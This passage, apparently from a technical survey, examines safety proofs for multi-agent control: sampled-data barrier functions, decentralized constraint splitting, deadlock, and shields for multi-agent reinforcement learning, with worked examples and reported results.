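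A clearance of just over 1 m at every sampling instant is enough to rule out collisions between instants, since two vehicles that approach and separate at no more than 20 m/s need more than 0.05 seconds to touch and more than another 0.05 seconds to restore the clearance. Raising the required clearance in the BH-CBF to this value would extend its theorem to all times, if the model matches the true positions at the sampling instants. But it would also prevent oncoming cars from passing each other in narrow lanes, where they move fast but hardly toward each other.

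More precise bounds waste less space. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, start from the observation that satisfying the continuous barrier condition only at the sampling instants does not ensure safety, because the control stays constant while the state moves on. One of their remedies bounds how sharply the margin can curve downward within a step. With $T$ now the sampling period, $\eta\ge 0$ a bound on $-\ddot h$ and $0<\gamma\le 1$ a constant, they require (in the sign convention used here)

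$$\dot h(x_k,u_k)\ \ge\ -\frac{\gamma}{T}\,h(x_k)+\frac{1}{2}T\eta .$$

At a time $\tau$ after the sampling instant, integrating twice gives

$$h\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac{\gamma\tau}{T}\Big)h(x_k)+\frac{1}{2}\,\eta\,\tau\,(T-\tau)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Breeden and colleagues prove that this extra term is at most half the one from their simpler bound, which uses only how fast the state changes and the Lipschitz constants of the condition. For the car behind a stopped obstacle, with $h=d-v^2/(2b)$ and accelerations between −6 and 3 m/s², $\eta$ is 4.5 m/s². With $\gamma=1$, the condition rules out only the last 2.25 cm of margin, where even full braking fails to satisfy it.

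Those 2.25 cm show that a timing margin does not ensure recursive feasibility. An admissible control can bring the car into the excluded strip, where no control satisfies the condition, even though full braking would still keep $h$ constant. The theorem covers controllers that satisfy the condition at every step, but it does not prove that such a controller exists. Tan and colleagues include existence in their definition of a barrier function, so the designer still has to verify it.

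*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a weaker guarantee that needs no extra margin. A slightly enlarged set stays invariant if the error from holding the control is small enough, which fast sampling can ensure. A digital controller also holds the backup policy's braking command between updates, so *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) defines the invariant set through the backup maneuver as the digital controller executes it. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, extend the extra margin to high-order constraints with bounded disturbances and measurement errors.

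Theorem 1 also assumes that the control takes effect at the instant the state is measured. But the centralized filter must first solve a single problem for all vehicles, and in timing tests by Xu and colleagues with 20 or more vehicles, this took longer than the 0.1-second time step.

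## Proofs for agents that act at the same time

If each vehicle runs its own filter instead of leaving all controls to one computer, the problems become small, but the vehicles must choose their controls at the same time. Whether vehicle 1 can safely keep its speed then depends on whether vehicle 2 brakes in the same step. A proof for separate filters must therefore replace each constraint on a pair of controls with two constraints, one per vehicle, that together imply the original. It must also show that each vehicle can always satisfy its own constraint.

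Garg and colleagues call a system decentralized if its agents decide without communicating and distributed if they exchange information. They note that researchers mix up the two words. By their definitions, the filter that Xu and colleagues call fully decentralized is distributed, because it needs a broadcast at every step.

### Splitting a rate of change

In continuous time the split can be exact, because the rate at which a distance changes is a sum of one term per agent. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, consider robots in the plane that can accelerate in any direction, robot $i$ by at most $a_i$. Let $r$ be the distance between robots $i$ and $j$, $D$ the required separation, $n$ the unit vector from $j$ to $i$, and $c$ the speed at which they approach each other. Their barrier function compares $c$ with the highest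 closing speed from which joint braking still preserves the separation:

$$h_{ij}=\sqrt{2(a_i+a_j)(r-D)}-c .$$

With $\gamma h^3$ as the permitted rate of decrease, the barrier condition becomes a demand for relative braking,

$$n\cdot u_i-n\cdot u_j\ \ge\ R_{ij}=\frac{(a_i+a_j)\,c}{\sqrt{2(a_i+a_j)(r-D)}}-\frac{w^2}{r}-\gamma h_{ij}^3 ,$$

where $w$ is the relative speed perpendicular to the line between the robots. The present state determines $R_{ij}$, so only the left side depends on what the robots choose.

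Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, divide the demand in proportion to the acceleration limits:

$$n\cdot u_i\ \ge\ \frac{a_i}{a_i+a_j}R_{ij},\qquad -\,n\cdot u_j\ \ge\ \frac{a_j}{a_i+a_j}R_{ij}.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives the pair condition. Suppose two robots with acceleration limits of 2 m/s² and 1 m/s² approach each other at 3 m/s, with 1.5 m left beyond the required separation. Then $h_{ij}=0$ and $R_{ij}=3$ m/s², and the proportional split requires each robot to brake at exactly its limit. An equal split would require 1.5 m/s² from the second robot, which can manage only 1 m/s². As long as $h_{ij}\ge 0$, $R_{ij}$ never exceeds $a_i+a_j$, so with a single neighbor the proportional shares stay within the limits.

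The 2016 paper also gives a split in which each robot is responsible for its own contribution to $\dot h_{ij}$. The two inequalities again imply the pair condition, but they can require too much of one robot. If the sluggish robot approaches while the agile one stands still, the sluggish robot has to brake at 3 m/s². Under the proportional split, it brakes at 1 m/s² while the agile one accelerates away at 2 m/s². A car that cannot reverse cannot accelerate away from oncoming traffic in this way, so this barrier function cannot be used at the junction unchanged.

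Under the 2017 theorem, no pair in the group ever comes too close if every pair starts with $h_{ij}\ge 0$ and the controls satisfy every pair condition. The theorem assumes that such controls exist, but Wang and colleagues warn that the set of permitted controls may become empty as the group grows. For that case they add emergency braking, which they describe as always feasible.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2021) uses the same safe set in MARL. Its algorithm, MADDPG-CBF, extends MADDPG, which uses centralized training with decentralized execution. Each agent has a cooperative barrier function for every nearby agent and a non-cooperative one for every nearby obstacle, and the agent's filter enforces all of them.

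The cooperative constraint limits the difference $u_i-u_j$ but does not specify each agent's share. Cai and colleagues instead assume that each agent has access to its neighbors' accelerations. An agent can measure the acceleration its neighbor applied in the last step, but not the one its neighbor is choosing at the same time. Suppose the constraint requires relative braking of 1 m/s² and both agents braked at 1 m/s² in the last step. If each treats the other's braking as sufficient, both release the brakes and the relative braking drops to zero. The theorem holds if the two accelerations jointly satisfy the constraint, but separate filters need an additional rule to ensure that they do.

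In the test, two agents patrolled a square with three obstacles. Over 25,000 training episodes, the filtered agents had no collisions, while unfiltered MADDPG had 12,634. With only two agents, the test does not show what happens when an agent must avoid several moving neighbors at once.

### Two safe moves that are unsafe together

Over a finite control step, the change in distance is no longer a sum of one term per agent. Take two agents at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ that must stay at least 0.9 apart. The first considers moving to $(0.2,0.6)$ and checks this against the other's current position:

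$$\sqrt{(1-0.2)^2+0.6^2}=1.0 .$$

The second considers $(0.8,0.6)$ and also finds a distance of 1.0. Both moves pass, so the agents carry them out and end up 0.6 apart.

Each agent advances 0.2 toward the other and moves 0.6 sideways. If only one agent moves, its sideways movement makes up for the distance lost by advancing. When both move sideways in the same direction, there is no sideways offset between them, so their advances bring them 0.4 closer together.

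Predicting the other agent's braking instead of assuming that it stands still does not remove the error. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues checked each vehicle against the other's predicted braking maneuver and let each use half of the permitted decrease in the margin. With this filter, the vehicles left the certified set in 4 of 60 simulated runs. No collision followed, but the proof no longer applied in those runs.

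### Budgets along a common direction

Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues corrects the split by fixing the direction of measurement before either vehicle chooses an action. At every step, each vehicle broadcasts its state and route, from which both vehicles of a pair compute the two backup maneuvers. For each future step $t$, they obtain the gap $\bar d_t$ between the two predicted rectangles and the unit vector $n_t$, pointing from $j$ to $i$, along which this gap is measured.

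Let $\varepsilon$ be the required clearance and $B$ the pair's backup value, the smallest $\bar d_t-\varepsilon$. The barrier condition requires a margin of at least $(1-\lambda)B$ at the next step. The vehicles may therefore use up

$$\eta_t=\bar d_t-\varepsilon-(1-\lambda)B$$

of the gap between them. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ m, $B=2$ m and $\lambda=0.5$, the budget is 1 m at the step where the maneuvers come closest and 4 m at a step where the gap is 5.1 m.

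Each vehicle receives a share of this budget, $\rho^i$ or $\rho^j$, with $\rho^i+\rho^j=1$. Let $q_c^i(u^i)$ be the corners of vehicle $i$ at step $t$ if it applies $u^i$ now and brakes afterwards, and $\bar q_c^i$ its corners if it brakes from the start. Vehicle $i$ must satisfy

$$\min_c\, n_t\cdot q_c^i(u^i)\ \ge\ \min_c\, n_t\cdot \bar q_c^i-\rho^i\eta_t ,$$

so its nearest corner may move toward $j$ by at most its share. Vehicle $j$ satisfies the mirrored inequality.

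The proof first shows that each vehicle always has a solution. In the certified set, $B\ge 0$, so $\eta_t\ge\lambda B\ge 0$. A vehicle that brakes immediately has the corners $\bar q_c^i$ and uses none of its budget, so it passes the check whatever the other vehicle does.

If both vehicles satisfy their inequalities, together they reduce the gap along $n_t$ by at most $\rho^i\eta_t+\rho^j\eta_t=\eta_t$, so at least $\bar d_t-\eta_t=\varepsilon+(1-\lambda)B$ remains. The distance between two rectangles is the largest gap over all directions, so it is at least the gap along $n_t$. This holds for every $t$, so the margin at the next step is at least $(1-\lambda)B$. As in the centralized proof, the vehicles therefore stay in the certified set, where each again has a solution.

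The two agents above are treated as points that stay put under the backup policy, and the gap between them is 1.0 along the horizontal axis. With a required separation of 0.9 and $\lambda=1$, the budget is 0.1. Each agent's advance of 0.2 exceeds the whole budget, so the filter rejects both moves however the budget is split.

The theorem holds for any shares that add up to one. Xu and colleagues give more to the vehicle that has the other in front of it, because a half share would be wasted on a vehicle that is driving away. A car following another whose center is 15 m ahead gets 81 percent of the budget. Pairs that cannot reach each other before stopping need no inequality. For two cars at 10 m/s with the limits used in the simulation, this applies when their centers are more than about 29 m apart. The split makes the filter reject some joint controls that the centralized filter would accept,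 because a vehicle cannot use what its neighbor leaves unused. In return, the mean computing time rose only from 3.3 to 8.0 milliseconds as the number of vehicles grew from 2 to 50.

### Conflicting constraints

A group may have no safe maneuver even when every pair in it has one. Suppose robots A, B and C are lined up in a corridor too narrow for sidestepping. Each can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and they must stay 1 m apart. B is at rest, while A and C approach it from opposite sides at 1 m/s, each 1.25 m away. A and B are safe as a pair because A can brake while B retreats, which uses only the 0.25 m they have beyond the required distance. The same is true of B and C. A and C are also safe as a pair, since they are 2.5 m apart and can both brake. But the three together have no safe maneuver, because B cannot retreat from A and C at the same time.

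But B cannot retreat in both directions. A and C each need 0.5 m to stop, so they come to rest at most 1.5 m apart, but they must be at least 2 m apart for B to fit safely between them. No control can prevent a violation, even though all three functions $h_{ij}$ are nonnegative at the start. Emergency braking can therefore be a complete fallback only from a smaller set of starting states than the pairwise functions describe.

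*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) uses the established term "leaky corner" for such states, which lie in every pairwise safe set but outside the group's safe set. The paper gives an example with three simulated air taxis. Finding these states exactly would require computing reachability for the whole group, which is too computationally demanding.

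Xu and colleagues' certified set excludes leaky corners because it requires one joint maneuver that satisfies all constraints at once. In the corridor, B's backup is to stay where it is and A would stop 0.75 m from it, so the filter would have kept the robots out of this position. This approach needs a maneuver that ends in a safe standstill, which is impossible for Choi and colleagues' air taxis because they must fly at 60 knots or more to stay in the air.

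The layered method handles pairs of agents by computation and larger groups by learning. For each pair, it computes the Hamilton–Jacobi value $V$ offline, which here is the largest minimum distance the two agents can keep if they cooperate. The barrier function is $V$ minus the required separation. For air taxis, the relative state has five variables, and the computation took less than an hour on a graphics processor. In flight, each agent picks the neighbor with the smallest barrier value. Both agents in a pair solve the same problem for both actions, and each carries out its own action.

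A second value, $V_{\text{worst}}$, is the distance an agent can keep from another whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent can avoid all its neighbors forever if every pair is safe under cooperation and at most one neighbor is so close that $V_{\text{worst}}$ falls below the required separation. The agent coordinates with that neighbor, and the others can keep clear of the agent whatever it does. The result does not cover collisions among those others, whose evasive maneuvers may interfere with one another, so Choi and colleagues limit their formal guarantee to pairs.

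The learned policy is meant to keep groups of agents out of dangerous situations, so during training it is penalized when more than one other agent is within a certain range and approaching. In theory, a neighbor beyond this range poses no danger, even if it is hostile. For small drones the range is set to 1 m and the required separation to 0.5 m, but 1 m is too short at full speed. Two drones that are 1 m apart and fly head-on at 1 m/s each cannot keep the separation, even if both brake and swerve as hard as their limits allow. The training itself is not safe either, because the filter is off for the first half so that the policy can explore, and the enforced separation then grows from zero.

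In simulation, eight drones in two facing lines recorded no violations of the separation in 25 episodes. With an exponential barrier function, an older construction that ignores control limits, drones were too close in 8.8 percent of the recorded data, and with a learned barrier function in 9.1 percent. The results for air taxis were mixed:

| Scenario and training | Mean travel time | Share of data with too little separation |
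|---|---|---|
| 8 aircraft merging, no safety in training | 675.6 s | 0.055% |
| 8 aircraft merging, layered method | 450.5 s | 0.021% |
| 16 aircraft crossing, no safety in training | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
| 16 aircraft crossing, layered method | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

The layered method cut travel time by about a third in both scenarios, but it hardly reduced violations at the crossing. Neither the pair proof nor the continuous-time barrier condition covers this setting, in which several aircraft meet and commands change once per second.

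### What each proof expects of the other agents

| Filter | What the other agents must do | What each agent must know | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2016) | Satisfy their share of each pair condition | Neighbors' relative positions, velocities and acceleration limits | Any number of agents, provided every filter has a solution |
| Cai and colleagues | Choose accelerations that jointly satisfy the constraint | Also the neighbors' accelerations | One pair, or one agent and an obstacle |
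| Xu and colleagues | Run the same filter with the same decay rate | All neighbors' states, routes and parameters, without delay | Any number of agents, including the existence of a solution |
| Choi and colleagues | Solve the same problem for the pair | The relative state and the neighbor's nominal action | One pair |

Agents need less space between them when they cooperate. In the corridor, A approaches B at 1 m/s and needs a reserve of 0.25 m if B retreats, or 0.5 m if B is a stationary obstacle. The 2017 paper by Wang and colleagues covers stationary obstacles and obstacles that move at constant velocity. If B is hostile and chases A with the same acceleration and a top speed of 1 m/s, A has to reverse and needs 1.5 m. Such a worst-case guarantee requires only a limit on what the other agent can physically do, but dense traffic rarely leaves enough room for it. A statistical prediction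 of other drivers needs less space, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

Theorem 2 allows for small breaches of the rules. If vehicle $j$ exceeds its share by a distance $s$, the same addition leaves a margin of at least $(1-\lambda)B-s$. With $B=2$ m and $\lambda=0.5$, the pair stays in the certified set after one breach of up to 1 m, though with less margin for the next one. The theorem does not cover drivers who ignore the filter altogether, nor does it cover pedestrians and cyclists, whom Xu and colleagues leave to future work.

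They also assume that no message is lost, but their proof implies a way to handle losses that a vehicle detects. Braking satisfies a vehicle's inequalities for every possible direction $n_t$ and every nonnegative budget, and to compute it the vehicle needs only its own state and route. If every vehicle that lacks data from a neighbor within reach brakes for that step, the group stays in the certified set, even if neither vehicle in a pair receives the other's data. However, the vehicle must know that the neighbor exists and recognize outdated data. A position that arrives 0.1 seconds late is off by 1 m at 10 m/s, and the two vehicles then compute different directions and budgets, so their shares no longer sum to the required total. Garg and colleagues list communication delay and error among the field's open problems.

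Partial observation undermines the proofs only when the filter lacks information about a neighbor that could become dangerous. At the simulated limit of 50 km/h, Theorem 2 needs an inequality for two cars once they are within about 47 m of each other. If the sensor's range is shorter, or a building at the corner blocks its view, that inequality can be missing. A proof could still cover this case by assuming the worst about what might be hidden, for instance by limiting the speed at which a car approaches a blind corner.

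### Deadlock

Garg and colleagues distinguish safety, meaning that something bad never happens, from liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens. A permanent standstill can be safe, and a filter can itself cause one. Suppose two robots drive straight toward each other, each with its goal behind the other. Their nominal accelerations lie along the line between them, and the pair condition restricts only the component along this line, so the nearest permitted accelerations have no sideways component either. The robots slow down and stop facing each other at the minimum separation, because the filter blocks any further advance.

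The 2017 paper by Wang and colleagues adds a rule that detects such a standstill and perturbs the robots' motion in a consistent way, modeled on traffic rules. If both robots move to their own right, they can pass each other. The perturbed commands still go through the filter, so the safety proof still holds.

A learned policy can also avoid blockages by yielding early, though there is no proof that it always will. In a flight test by Choi and colleagues, three drones had to pass through the same two waypoints. When the policy had been trained without the filter, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint while the others passed it. That drone had to come back, and the flight took 25.29 seconds. When the policy had been trained with the filter, the flight took 12.95 seconds.

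## Shields for finite models

The proofs so far depend on a barrier function or a backup maneuver that somebody has to find. If the system has finitely many states and actions, a computer can instead check all of them to find the states from which the agents can still stay safe. A shield is the filter that results from this search. It requires a finite model of everything the agents and their surroundings can do, but no formula for a safety margin.

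### A game against the environment

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shields from single learners to MARL. The construction starts from a coarse finite model, called an abstraction, which assigns each joint state to an abstract state and lists what can follow each joint action. The abstraction can omit anything irrelevant to safety. The requirement is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For example, $\Box\neg\text{collision}$ means that a collision never occurs. LTL can also express rules that involve memory, such as "no vehicle enters the junction until the light has turned green". Any violation of such a safety rule shows after finitely many steps, so a finite automaton can detect it. For the traffic light rule, the automaton needs to store only whether the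 light has been green.

A state $s$ of the game consists of an abstract state and the automaton's memory. The agents choose a joint action $a$, and the environment, treated as an opponent, chooses the next state from the set $\operatorname{Post}(s,a)$ of possible successors. To find the states in which the agents can always win, the computer starts with the set $W_0$ of all states without a violation and repeatedly removes those from which every joint action might lead out of the set:

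$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\ \operatorname{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W_k\ \text{ for some joint action } a\}.$$

The removals end because there are finitely many states. The remaining set $W$ is the winning region, and it serves the same purpose as the set $C$ for barrier functions. From a state in $W$, the shield permits an action only if every possible successor lies in $W$.

Suppose two robots drive toward each other on a line of cells and every command takes effect one step late. If they are two cells apart and both moving, they will meet in the middle cell whatever they do, so the first pass removes this state. If they are four cells apart and both moving, they will be two cells apart after the next step, so the shield lets either robot keep driving, but not both.

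When the agents propose an unsafe joint action, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield replaces it with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer (2024) uses "post-shielding" for this kind of action replacement and "pre-shielding" for action masking.

### Two agents in a corridor

In an example by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, a blue and an orange agent share a corridor of six cells. Each can move left, move right or stay, and they must neither enter the same cell nor swap cells. If blue is directly to the left of orange in the middle of the corridor, the shield blocks three of the nine joint actions:

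| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue moves left | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Blue stays | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Blue moves right | blocked | blocked | allowed |

When one empty cell separates the agents, the shield blocks only the joint action in which both move into that cell. If blue chooses to stay and orange tries to move into blue's cell, the shield makes both stay and gives orange a penalty of 1.

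The safety proof uses the same induction as for barrier functions. The agents start in $W$, and every joint action that the shield executes keeps them there. The proof does not depend on the policy, so *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) states the result for any policy, during and after learning. Its shield considers only whether a transition is possible, not how likely it is. A successor with probability 0.0001 counts as much as one with probability 0.9, so the guarantee is pointwise.

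A larger penalty for collisions does not guarantee that agents will avoid them. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the penalty for agents that learned independently, collisions still occurred in evaluation, and on two of four maps the agents learned to give up on their targets.

### The number of joint states

On a 10-by-10 grid, one agent has 100 possible positions and four agents have up to $100^4=10^8$ joint positions. With five actions per agent, each joint position allows $5^4=625$ joint actions, so one pass of the computation may check 62.5 billion combinations. If the state also records which of four directions each agent faces, the number of states grows by a factor of $4^4=256$.

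ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a shield for three cars in a row, two of them under its control, and stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 percent of the computation done.

### One shield per region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduce the computation with factored shields, each of which supervises one region of the map. With the 10-by-10 grid divided into four blocks of 5 by 5 cells, each shield only has to track which of its 25 cells each agent is in, or that the agent is elsewhere. For four agents this gives $26^4$, or about 457,000, combinations. A shield that allows at most two agents in its block has only 676, but it must prevent a third agent from entering.

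An agent crossing a border needs permission from both the shield it is leaving and the shield it is joining. If either rejects the move, the agent stays where it is. Each shield must therefore allow for the possibility that a departing agent stays. For example, if blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4 try to swap cells across a border, the shield on the left rejects orange's move because blue might still be in cell 3. For the same reason, an agent that follows another across the border is delayed.

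The guarantee remains pointwise, provided that staying put is a safe response to a refusal. A car that needs several meters to stop has this option only if it sends its request early enough. The method also needs a component that collects every shield's decision at each step.

In tests with four agents and a shield, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues counted no collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without a shield, the same algorithm caused about 207 collisions in one scenario and 14,419 in the other. Brorholt and colleagues point out that factoring the shield saves little when many agents interact, because a single shield must then handle most of them.

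*Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* proposes shields that merge when agents come close to each other and split when the agents move apart, with formal safety guarantees during training and deployment. Brorholt and colleagues object that dynamic shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead and so do not ensure safety after those steps.

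### One shield per agent, without communication

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split a central shield into one shield per agent. Each agent receives its own set of permitted actions, and every combination of permitted actions must be safe. The algorithm starts from one safe joint action and enlarges the individual sets as long as every combination remains safe and every agent can still tell which state the shield is in.

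In the middle of the corridor, the largest such choice lets blue move left or stay and lets orange stay or move right. All four combinations are safe. But the agents can no longer move in the same direction together, which the central shield allows. Blue is not allowed to follow orange to the right, because orange might stay.

Melcer (2024) reports that agents with shields had no collisions during training or evaluation on grids, including in a task where the agents have momentum, while agents without a shield collided thousands of times during training. Melcer and colleagues also found that decentralized shields performed about as well as central ones in several tasks. The agents do not need to communicate while they act, but the method must first compute the central shield, so it must still handle the $10^8$ joint positions.

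### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central computation by giving each agent a small model that contains only what that agent observes. An observation counts as safe only if every joint state that could produce it is safe. Such a shield often does not exist, because each agent's safety depends on the other agents.

Their main example is a line of cars. Every second, each car chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s², and it must keep the gap to the car ahead above 0 and below 200 m. A crash damages and stops both cars. A car in the middle cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after a crash it can no longer control the gap ahead. Because none of its actions can rule this out, no shield exists for that car alone.

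The solution is to put the agents' safety guarantees in a fixed order and let each rely only on earlier ones. The last car's shield guarantees, without any assumption, that the car never hits the one ahead. The next car's shield can then assume that its car won't be hit from behind and guarantee that it never hits the car ahead of it, and so on up the line. Brorholt and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the local shields together enforce all the guarantees if the shields can be combined and each enforces its own guarantee assuming only earlier ones. The order prevents circular reasoning, in which two agents' guarantees depend on each other and neither has an independent basis.

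With the largest permitted gap reduced to 50 m, the central shield for three cars took 78 minutes to compute and the local one took 3 seconds. For gaps up to 200 m, a local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a line of ten could use a copy of it. Local shields give as strong a guarantee as a central shield, but a person has to find suitable promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. At a junction where two cars must each rely on the other to yield, there may be no suitable order.

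### Contracts with mutual promises

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows mutual promises through a contract that assigns each agent an LTL obligation, which all the other agents may rely on. In the corridor, orange could promise to move right whenever blue is directly behind it and the next cell is free. Blue may then follow, but orange may no longer stay where it is, so the contract allows some new safe combinations of moves and rules out others.

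The method certifies the whole contract at once. Let $x$ contain the joint state and the memory of the automata that watch the obligations. The computation removes states as before, but a state survives only if each agent $i$ has a nonempty set of actions $R^i$ such that

$$\operatorname{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W\quad\text{for every } a\in R^1\times\dots\times R^n .$$

A contract passes if its obligations together imply the global requirement and the starting state lies in the resulting region $W$. By Theorem 1, the agents then remain in $W$ and satisfy the global requirement as long as each chooses from its own set. The computation checks all the obligations together, so the proof does not assume any untested ones.

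The theorem assumes a finite model that preserves all relevant successors and the truth of every proposition in the formulas. To act without communication, each agent must also be able to work out its own action set from the contract and its past observations. Theorem 3 allows agents to switch between certified contracts during training, but only between episodes, because a mid-episode state may be safe under one contract but not under another. Under Theorem 2, the best safe policy remains available if some contract in the library permits it, but the theorem does not guarantee that learning will find it.

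Adalat and colleagues tested 15 algorithm variants in six simulated environments, with three runs of a million steps for each setting.

| Environment | Learning agents | Requirement | Contracts examined | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | Gaps stay within limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | 2 | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | 2 | No train gets into a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
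| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | No failed attempt to collect food | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | One agent's way back stays open | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE | 2 | No empty robot blocks one with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 |

They compared contracts with shields that permit an action only if it is safe whatever the teammates do. For Connector, Pressure Plate and RWARE, no such shield exists for the stated requirement. In the corridor, for example, if blue is against the wall in cell 1 and orange is in cell 2, blue has no action that is safe if orange moves left. In the other three environments, contracts earned more reward than these shields and came close to a centrally controlled baseline.

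Only the car platoon has a requirement about collisions, and it is a smaller version of the earlier example, with speeds of at most 2 instead of 20 m/s. The certification also works on the joint state, enlarged by the memory of the automata. Adalat and colleagues report that contracts did not significantly increase training time, but their timings exclude building the library. Contracts thus recover coordination that decentralized shields lose, but the required computation still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

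### Agents that see only part of the state

An agent that cannot see its neighbor must choose an action that is safe in every state consistent with what it has seen. The early multi-agent shields avoided this problem by requiring all agents to observe the same information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) drop that requirement in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*.

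In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each local shield a memory. The designer writes a small program that specifies which joint states may follow one another. Software turns this program into a central shield and then into local ones. Each local shield keeps a list of the situations that fit its agent's observations and permits only actions that are acceptable in all of them. In one example, two agents see nothing but start from a known position, and their shields guide them to their targets by counting steps.

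Yang and Yoshida use PRISM, a program that computes probabilities in finite models, to bound the chance of an unsafe state over all policies. For the two blind agents, this bound is zero. The calculation is a proof for that model, but the paper contains no safety theorem for the construction, so a new map requires a new calculation. The finite model must include every possible transition and observation.

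Their tests used two or three agents on small grids with obstacles. The table gives results for agents that act at random on a 4-by-4 grid. The cautious shield applies one rule to all observations, while the permissive shield distinguishes between them.

| Agents | Range of view | Shield | Collision | No safe action found | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
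| 2 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 cells | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | none | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 1 cell | cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

Every shielded row has zero collisions, but with three agents and a view of one cell, the permissive shield found no safe action in 41.4 percent of cases. The collision count does not cover what happens next, when a moving vehicle would still have to act. The cautious shield never failed in this way because it mostly kept the agents in place. Yang and Yoshida also count a collision only when two agents end a step in the same cell, so they do not count agents that swap cells, although two robots in a narrow corridor could not pass through each other.

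### Behavior that the model leaves out

All these proofs concern the finite model. They carry over to the real system only if the model contains every behavior of the real system. Let $f$ assign each real joint state $x$ to an abstract state. Whenever the real system can move from $x$ to $x'$ under the joint action $a$, the model needs the corresponding transition,

$$f(x')\in\operatorname{Post}(f(x),a),$$

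and an abstract state may count as safe only if all the real states it stands for are safe. A map with the first property defines a simulation relation. Every real trajectory then has a counterpart in the model, and if the counterpart is safe, so is the real one. The model may contain behavior that never occurs, which makes the shield more cautious, but a single missing transition can invalidate the proof.

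Such a mistake is possible even in the corridor example, where the model records the distance between the agents rather than their cells. If both agents move left, the model predicts that the distance stays the same. But if blue is in cell 1 and orange is next to it, a wall stops blue and orange moves into blue's cell. The shield allows this collision unless the model also includes this transition or records the agents' cells.

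Discretizing continuous motion creates the same problem in most cells. At 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 m in 0.1 seconds. Suppose a designer divides the road into 1 m cells, numbered from 0, and simulates one step from the center of each cell. From 0.5 m the car gets to 1.9 m, so the model contains a transition from cell 0 to cell 1. But a car at 0.8 m gets to 2.2 m, which is in cell 2. If a stopped car occupies the road from 2 m onward, the shield permits the step and the cars collide. The model is wrong for any position beyond 0.6 m in the cell, and a test that always starts from cell centers would not reveal this error.

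Adding the missing transition makes the model sound, but uncertainty about the car's position then grows with each step. After ten steps at constant speed, a car that started anywhere in cell 0 is in cell 14. According to the corrected model, it could be in any cell from 10 to 20, because the model discards the car's position within the cell at every step. A shield must keep all eleven cells free of other vehicles. Smaller cells reduce this excess caution, but halving the cell width in two dimensions multiplies the number of joint positions of four agents by 256.

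Without a proven simulation relation, a shield is only known to work in the cases that have been tested. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their four-agent tests by restricting positions in a continuous simulator to multiples of 0.1, so their result of zero collisions applies only to the restricted simulator. Brorholt and colleagues used discretized states and left continuous systems to future work. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present software that computes shields and connects them to common learning libraries. The user still writes the model and the function that translates observations into abstract states, except in a set of grid environments for which the software generates the model. A mistake in either can invalidate the guarantee. The software can replace random events with an adversary's choices, which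 protects against wrong probabilities but not against events missing from the model. If the transition probabilities are estimated from samples, the guarantee is statistical.

### Starts without a safe action

A shield built from a correct model cannot guarantee safety if the first state lies outside the winning region $W$. For example, two robots that start two cells apart, already moving toward each other, will collide under any shield if their commands take effect one step late. The definitions of Brorholt and colleagues cover only starts inside $W$. With a finite model, the training software can look up at every reset whether the start is in $W$ and discard it if not. Permitting fewer actions can also rule out starts that a central shield could handle, as in the three environments where Adalat and colleagues found no shield without contracts.

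Tools differ in what they do when no safe action exists. Adalat and colleagues' algorithm reports failure before training if it finds no contract that covers all starting states. Yang and Yoshida's local shields return a failure symbol during the run. Pranger and Könighofer's software permits the least dangerous actions and lets the run continue. This is reasonable when a crash may still be avoidable, but an active shield then no longer guarantees that the agents are safe.

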